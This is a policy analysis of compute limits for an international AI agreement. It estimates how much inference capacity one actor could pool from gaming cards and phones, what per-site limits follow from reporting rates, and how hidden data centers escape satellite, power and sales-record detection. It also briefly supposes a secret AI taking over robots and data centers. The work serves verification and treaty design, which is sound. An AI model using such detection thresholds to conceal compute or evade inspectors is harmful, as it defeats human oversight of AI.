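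The same hidden stock could matter more under a stricter agreement. In the online discussion of Plan A that the AI Futures Project opened, one of the plan's authors wrote that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under the plan but might bring a lot if the rest of the world had stopped AI development. By 2040 a secret project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. A participant who favored dismantling the chip industry was less worried. This participant guessed that most hidden chips would break after about five years, and the project could not replace them. A secret AI would also have fewer robots and data centers to take over, because the world would have given them up.

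The point about breakage is weaker for exempt devices, because their owner can replace a worn-out gaming card in any shop. The rest of the exchange also applies to an inference limit. The less computing power the agreement leaves to everyone else, the more a pool of a given size matters. But comparing a pool with world capacity only helps to judge who would win a race. Someone who runs a finished model to attack hospital computers needs a certain amount of output, however much computing power others have, so a drafter also needs an absolute figure. The examples below use 1,000 H100-equivalents, the level at which Aguirre's scheme would start to require permission.

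### How much one actor could draw from exempt devices

Four factors determine the capacity that one actor could obtain:

capacity = number of devices × H100-equivalents per device × share the actor controls × pooling efficiency

Pooling efficiency is the pool's output divided by the output of data-center chips that have the same total rating and run the same model. It is about 0.35 for the 5,400 RTX 5090s that match the output of 1,000 H100s. The table applies the formula to gaming cards and phones, with devices rated by memory bandwidth.

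| Factor | Gaming cards, low | Gaming cards, high | Phones, low | Phones, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices in the world | 105 million | 210 million | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion |
| H100-equivalents each | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| Share one actor controls | 0.3% | 7% | 0.2% | 25% |
| Pooling efficiency | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 3,000 | 670,000 | 1,300 | 730,000 |

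Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million graphics cards shipped for desktop computers in 2024, so the two stocks represent three and six years of sales. The ratings are for the RTX 4060, a popular mid-range card, and the older RTX 3070. In the low case, the actor controls about 300,000 cards for eight hours a day, roughly as many cards as Folding@home had at its peak. In the high case, it controls about 15 million cards that run all day, as many as once mined Ethereum. The efficiency figure comes from the RTX 5090 and is only a rough guide to weaker cards, which must run smaller models.

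The GSMA, the mobile industry's association, estimated that 4.3 billion people owned a smartphone in 2023. In the low case, each phone has a memory bandwidth of 51 GB per second, and in the high case, every phone is an iPhone 18 Pro. The shares represent an app with about nine million users and a company that can update every iPhone. Pooling efficiency is poor because a phone would answer one request at a time, while an H100 could serve hundreds. With a 1.5 GB model and 0.1 GB per conversation, a phone would produce only about 6 percent of the output that the same bandwidth would provide in a data center. Using the phone only while it charges overnight reduces this to 2 percent, and overheating could halve that.

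The share that one actor controls affects the result most. It is 23 times as large in the high case as in the low case for gaming cards, and 125 times as large for phones, while no other factor differs by more than three times. A lower performance limit for each device would reduce the first two factors, perhaps by half. Rules that stop anyone from controlling millions of devices could reduce the result by far more.

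Neither high case is likely. The Ethereum miners were many people working independently, and the stockpiles IAPS simulated reached millions of cards only after ten years of buying. A million RTX 3070s running all day would supply about 45,000 H100-equivalents. The phone figure also overstates the danger, because phones can run only models of a few gigabytes.

A government might still try to increase the share. Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues that the United States should use its idle laptops and other local devices alongside data centers, and estimates a gain of 30 to 40 percent. Devices that answered only their owners' questions would not be pooled in the usual sense. But a country with a cap on its data centers could move ordinary customers to their own devices and use the freed data center capacity for other work. An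 exemption therefore loosens a national cap even if every owner obeys the rules.

### From a tolerated pool to a limit for each site

Suppose a drafter will tolerate a pool of 1,000 H100-equivalents and wants at least an even chance that one of its sites comes to light if the pool is larger. If each site has a 0.5 percent chance of being reported, the owner reaches even odds at 138 sites. The limit for each site is then

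site limit = tolerated pool ÷ (number of sites × pooling efficiency)

which gives 1,000 ÷ (138 × 0.35), or about 21 H100-equivalents. That is 39 RTX 5090s. Servers with H100s lose nothing when they run separate copies of a model, so their limit would be about 7. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Chance of a report per site | Chance of finding at least one site | Number of sites | Limit per site, gaming cards | Limit per site, H100 servers |
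|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 34 | 83 | 29 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 138 | 21 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 598 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 693 | 4 | 1 |

MIRI's limit of 16 is within this range, but so is almost any figure from 1 to 80. Halving the chance of a report halves the limit. A treaty body could estimate that chance by setting up harmless test sites and counting how many people report them, which would cost little compared with the rest of the agreement. Until someone does this, any threshold derived from a level of risk will depend mostly on the reporting rate its drafter chose.

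### Why the published floors differ

The existing proposals set their floors on other grounds. The table below also shows what each floor would mean for inference, based on the earlier estimate that a server with eight H100s can hold 604 conversations at once with Gemma 4 31B.

| Proposal | Floor in H100-equivalents | What the floor is for | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 | registration and monitoring | 1,200 |
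| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 | a license | 7,600 |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 | regular permission | 76,000 |
| Baker and colleagues | thousands of chips | detailed verification | 150,000 or more |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 10,000 | finding hidden sites | 760,000 |

Scher and colleagues set the lowest threshold in the table, as a compromise between preventing split training runs and sparing ordinary people. A 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggested a lower one, eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Either threshold can be legally binding even if inspectors would miss many violations, just as taxes apply to cash payments that no one sees.

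*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more demanding task, which is letting states check which models, data and code a rival used without stealing any of them. Its six methods are security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper limits verification to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that it can cover frontier training and mass deployment without intruding on smaller activities. A threshold in the tens of chips would extend these methods to university laboratories and gaming cafés.

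That scope includes large-scale inference, and the framework also calls for checks against "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". But the condition about months fits training better than inference. A pool of 5,400 gaming cards could generate about 280 billion tokens in a day, so its owner might finish a harmful task and disband the pool within a week.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a hidden facility must be before inspectors can no longer find it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large water-cooled machinery, often with cooling towers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look odd in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals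 and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In the study behind the estimate, software examining satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centers in the world use more than 10 megawatts, but a 100-chip site would use only 100 kilowatts, which would be hard to distinguish from the use of millions of medium-sized businesses. Sales records help more. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search would leave about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out that owners who actively conceal a site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents there. They add that the figure of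 10,000 rests on a single study that used public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The highest floor is 625 times the lowest because the two measure different things. Scher and colleagues chose the size at which an owner must come forward, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimated the size at which inspectors would probably find an owner who had not. The numbers are compatible. Between them is a wide range in which the law would apply but compliance would depend on declarations, sales records and informants. Raising the legal floor to 10,000 would match it to what satellites can detect, but ten owners could then lawfully hold, between them, as much computing power as Aguirre's cap allows a single system.

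Neither figure covers consumer devices, because Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis. They leave to later research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. One of their more hopeful conclusions also doesn't hold for exempt devices. If inspectors track every new AI chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Nobody would track new gaming cards this way, so inspectors would have to keep searching for pools of them.

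A reader commenting on *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that summarizes the paper, noted that a pause on research would be harder to monitor if people could still run existing models, because a busy site would no longer be suspicious. An inference limit removes this problem for data centers, but the exemption brings it back elsewhere, since a room of busy gaming cards may be legal.

### Plan A's estimate for phones and computers

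Plan A instead estimates that one dangerous project would need 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* does not show the calculation behind this estimate, but a rough check suggests that it is reasonable for training. The world has about 6 billion phones and computers, so that share is 300 to 600 million devices. If each has a hundredth of an H100's processing speed, together they are rated at 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents. For a training run that would occupy 200,000 H100s in a data center, the estimate then implies a pooling efficiency of 3 to 7 percent. Better methods could raise that efficiency. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes techniques that reduce the necessary bandwidth by a factor of 100, and others that divide a model among machines so that gaming cards with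 little memory can take part.

For inference, the estimate is reassuring about phones but not about gaming cards. Matching Aguirre's cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 330 to 670 million typical phones, or 8 to 15 percent of the world's total, which is close to Plan A's figure for training. It would take only about 2.2 million RTX 3070s running all day, or 1 to 2 percent of the world's gaming cards. Matching 1,000 H100s would take 22,000 RTX 3070s, or about one gaming card in every 5,000 to 10,000. A percentage of all devices doesn't show this difference, because it counts a cheap phone and a gaming card equally.

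Plan A would require redesigned consumer chips, tradable permits or both once production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level. If governments used both, makers would need permits for ordinary chips but could sell any number of redesigned ones. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

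This trigger would need two changes to work for an inference limit. First, makers would need permits for redesigned chips that cannot train models as well as for chips that can. A chip that cannot train can usually still run models, so unlimited sales of redesigned chips would let inference capacity keep growing. Second, the permits should apply to each unit of memory bandwidth and processing performance instead of each device. Otherwise, makers would respond to a shortage of permits by selling fewer but more powerful machines.

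Production is also a slow signal. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every nine months, a training run that takes 5 to 10 percent of the world's devices today would take 0.3 to 0.6 percent in three years, even if production didn't grow. Plan A would slow research on algorithms, so the share would probably fall more slowly than that. Still, a trigger based on what exempt devices can do would respond sooner than one based on how many are made.

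### What happens to a fixed number

A fixed limit on each device would affect gamers long before anyone else. Suppose the limit is 0.6 H100-equivalents, just above the RTX 5090. The memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's best gaming cards has grown by about 14 percent a year, so the next generation would exceed the limit. At the same growth rate, the best phones would take more than 20 years to reach it. A fixed limit on each site would tighten more gradually. Twenty-nine RTX 5090s fit within the bandwidth of 16 H100s, but only about 15 of the best gaming cards available would fit after five years, and about eight after ten.

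A fixed threshold would let the risk grow, because models of a given size keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities. If capability per unit of inference improved as fast as training algorithms have, the limit would have to halve every nine months, or fall by 60 percent a year. A device limit of 0.6 H100-equivalents would drop to about 0.04 in three years, barely above an iPhone 18 Pro. Inference may not improve at that rate, since the figure comes from research on training. But even at half the pace, the limit would fall to the level of phones in about six years.

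Falling prices similarly reduce the cost of breaking the rules. Alexander estimates that the price of chips with the same performance falls about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a pool that costs $27 million today would cost about $4.5 million in five years.

No threshold can keep ordinary owners exempt and also hold the danger at its current level. As models improve, the threshold would have to fall to hold capability constant, and the limits would soon apply to everyone's devices. If the threshold instead rises with consumer hardware, exempt devices gain capability from the extra computing power as well as from better models.

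### Fixed, indexed and reviewed limits

The United States ran into the first half of this problem with export controls on computers. In the late 1990s, exporters had to notify the government before sending a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, exceeded that level in 1999. Changing the threshold required a six-month review by Congress. The government raised it to 6,500 million in January 2000, 85,000 million in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002, 95 times the original level. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because it rated single computers and ignored that many weaker ones could be linked.

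An index would avoid these delays by changing the limit automatically. The limit could be a multiple of the median rating of new gaming cards, which a maker could raise only by selling millions of better cards. It should not follow the best gaming card on sale, because NVIDIA could then raise the limit by releasing a faster card.

Some readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Alexander's essay appeared, would instead tie the home limit to the strongest monitored systems, keeping a wide gap between the two. This works for dangers that defenders can counter with stronger AI, but not for a new pathogen.

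Other readers of the blog disagreed about whether any such line would last. One argued that the law often draws arbitrary lines, such as the US limit of four rodent hairs per 100 grams of apple butter. Another replied that nobody makes money by putting more hair in apple butter, whereas chipmakers would immediately design the most capable chip that fell just outside the rules, and regulators would keep extending the rules until they applied to nearly every computer. The history of the H20 supports the prediction about chipmakers, but the one about regulators is less certain because the US government has also loosened its controls, most recently with the January 2026 rule.

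A reviewed limit depends on people to judge new evidence. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the training-compute threshold for models with systemic risk without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. For exempt devices, the most useful evidence would be a yearly test in which a laboratory runs the best open-weight models on the best exempt devices and measures what the models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Reviewers can respond to surprises that an index would miss, but device makers would lobby them, and a review that takes longer than a product cycle would always be out of date.

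These methods work better together because the device limit and the pool limit serve different purposes. The device limit mainly protects ordinary owners, so it can follow an index of what they buy. The pool limit restricts the share that one actor controls, which has the largest effect on capacity, so reviewers should hold it steady or lower it as models improve. The rules would then get stricter each year for someone with fifty new gaming cards, while an owner with one would stay exempt.

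Even this arrangement can last only until a single gaming card reaches the pool limit. If cards keep improving at their recent rate, that will take more than 25 years with the limit fixed at 16 H100-equivalents, but a little over three if reviewers cut the limit by 60 percent a year. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a deal between governments that do not trust each other becomes impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, and the plan is meant to be complete before then. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the limits must hold for about eleven years after the 2029 deal. The arrangement might last that long if the pool limit falls slowly, but not if it falls as fast as algorithms improve.

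### Devices already sold

When the limit is lowered, some devices that people bought legally will exceed it. Taking them away would be unpopular and hard to enforce, so the exemption should depend on the limit in force when the device was first sold. It should cover individual devices but not collections of them, because otherwise anyone could build a large pool from older cards.

Announcing a lower limit in advance would also encourage people to stockpile. The new limit could apply to bulk purchases from the day of the announcement and to individual buyers some months later, which would give shops time to sell their stock. If cards last five years on average, as the participant in the Plan A discussion guessed, and a steady share fails each year, about a third of the old cards would still work after five years and an eighth after ten. A lower limit would therefore take most of a decade to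 have its full effect, so reviewers have to act on forecasts of what the devices will be able to run by then.

When a threshold rises, some registered devices may become exempt. The government should delete their entries, because otherwise the register would eventually list the owners of ordinary computers.

### Who decides

If the numbers were written into the treaty, every change would require a new negotiation. A technical body could act faster, but it would be deciding what billions of people may own. The treaty should therefore set the purpose of each limit and the largest change the body may make in a year. The United States and China would each want a veto. They would probably accept a limit on devices more easily than a national quota, because the same number would apply to everyone.

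Tradable permits would require the United States and China to agree on quotas again. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of Plan A, finds no obvious way to divide the plan's caps on robots and industrial computing between them. Equal limits per person would shrink China's lead in robots, while limits based on current numbers would preserve it, and the United States would object. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal and suggests postponing the robot cap until a year or two after the main agreement. Permits for consumer chips could wait longer, since Alexander doesn't expect production to reach the trigger before the mid-2030s without a boom.

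The treaty also has to specify what happens if the two countries cannot agree on a revision. In that case, the device limit should continue to follow its index, so that people who buy a new gaming card do not violate the treaty. The pool limit should stay at its last agreed value so that a deadlock does not allow anyone a larger pool.
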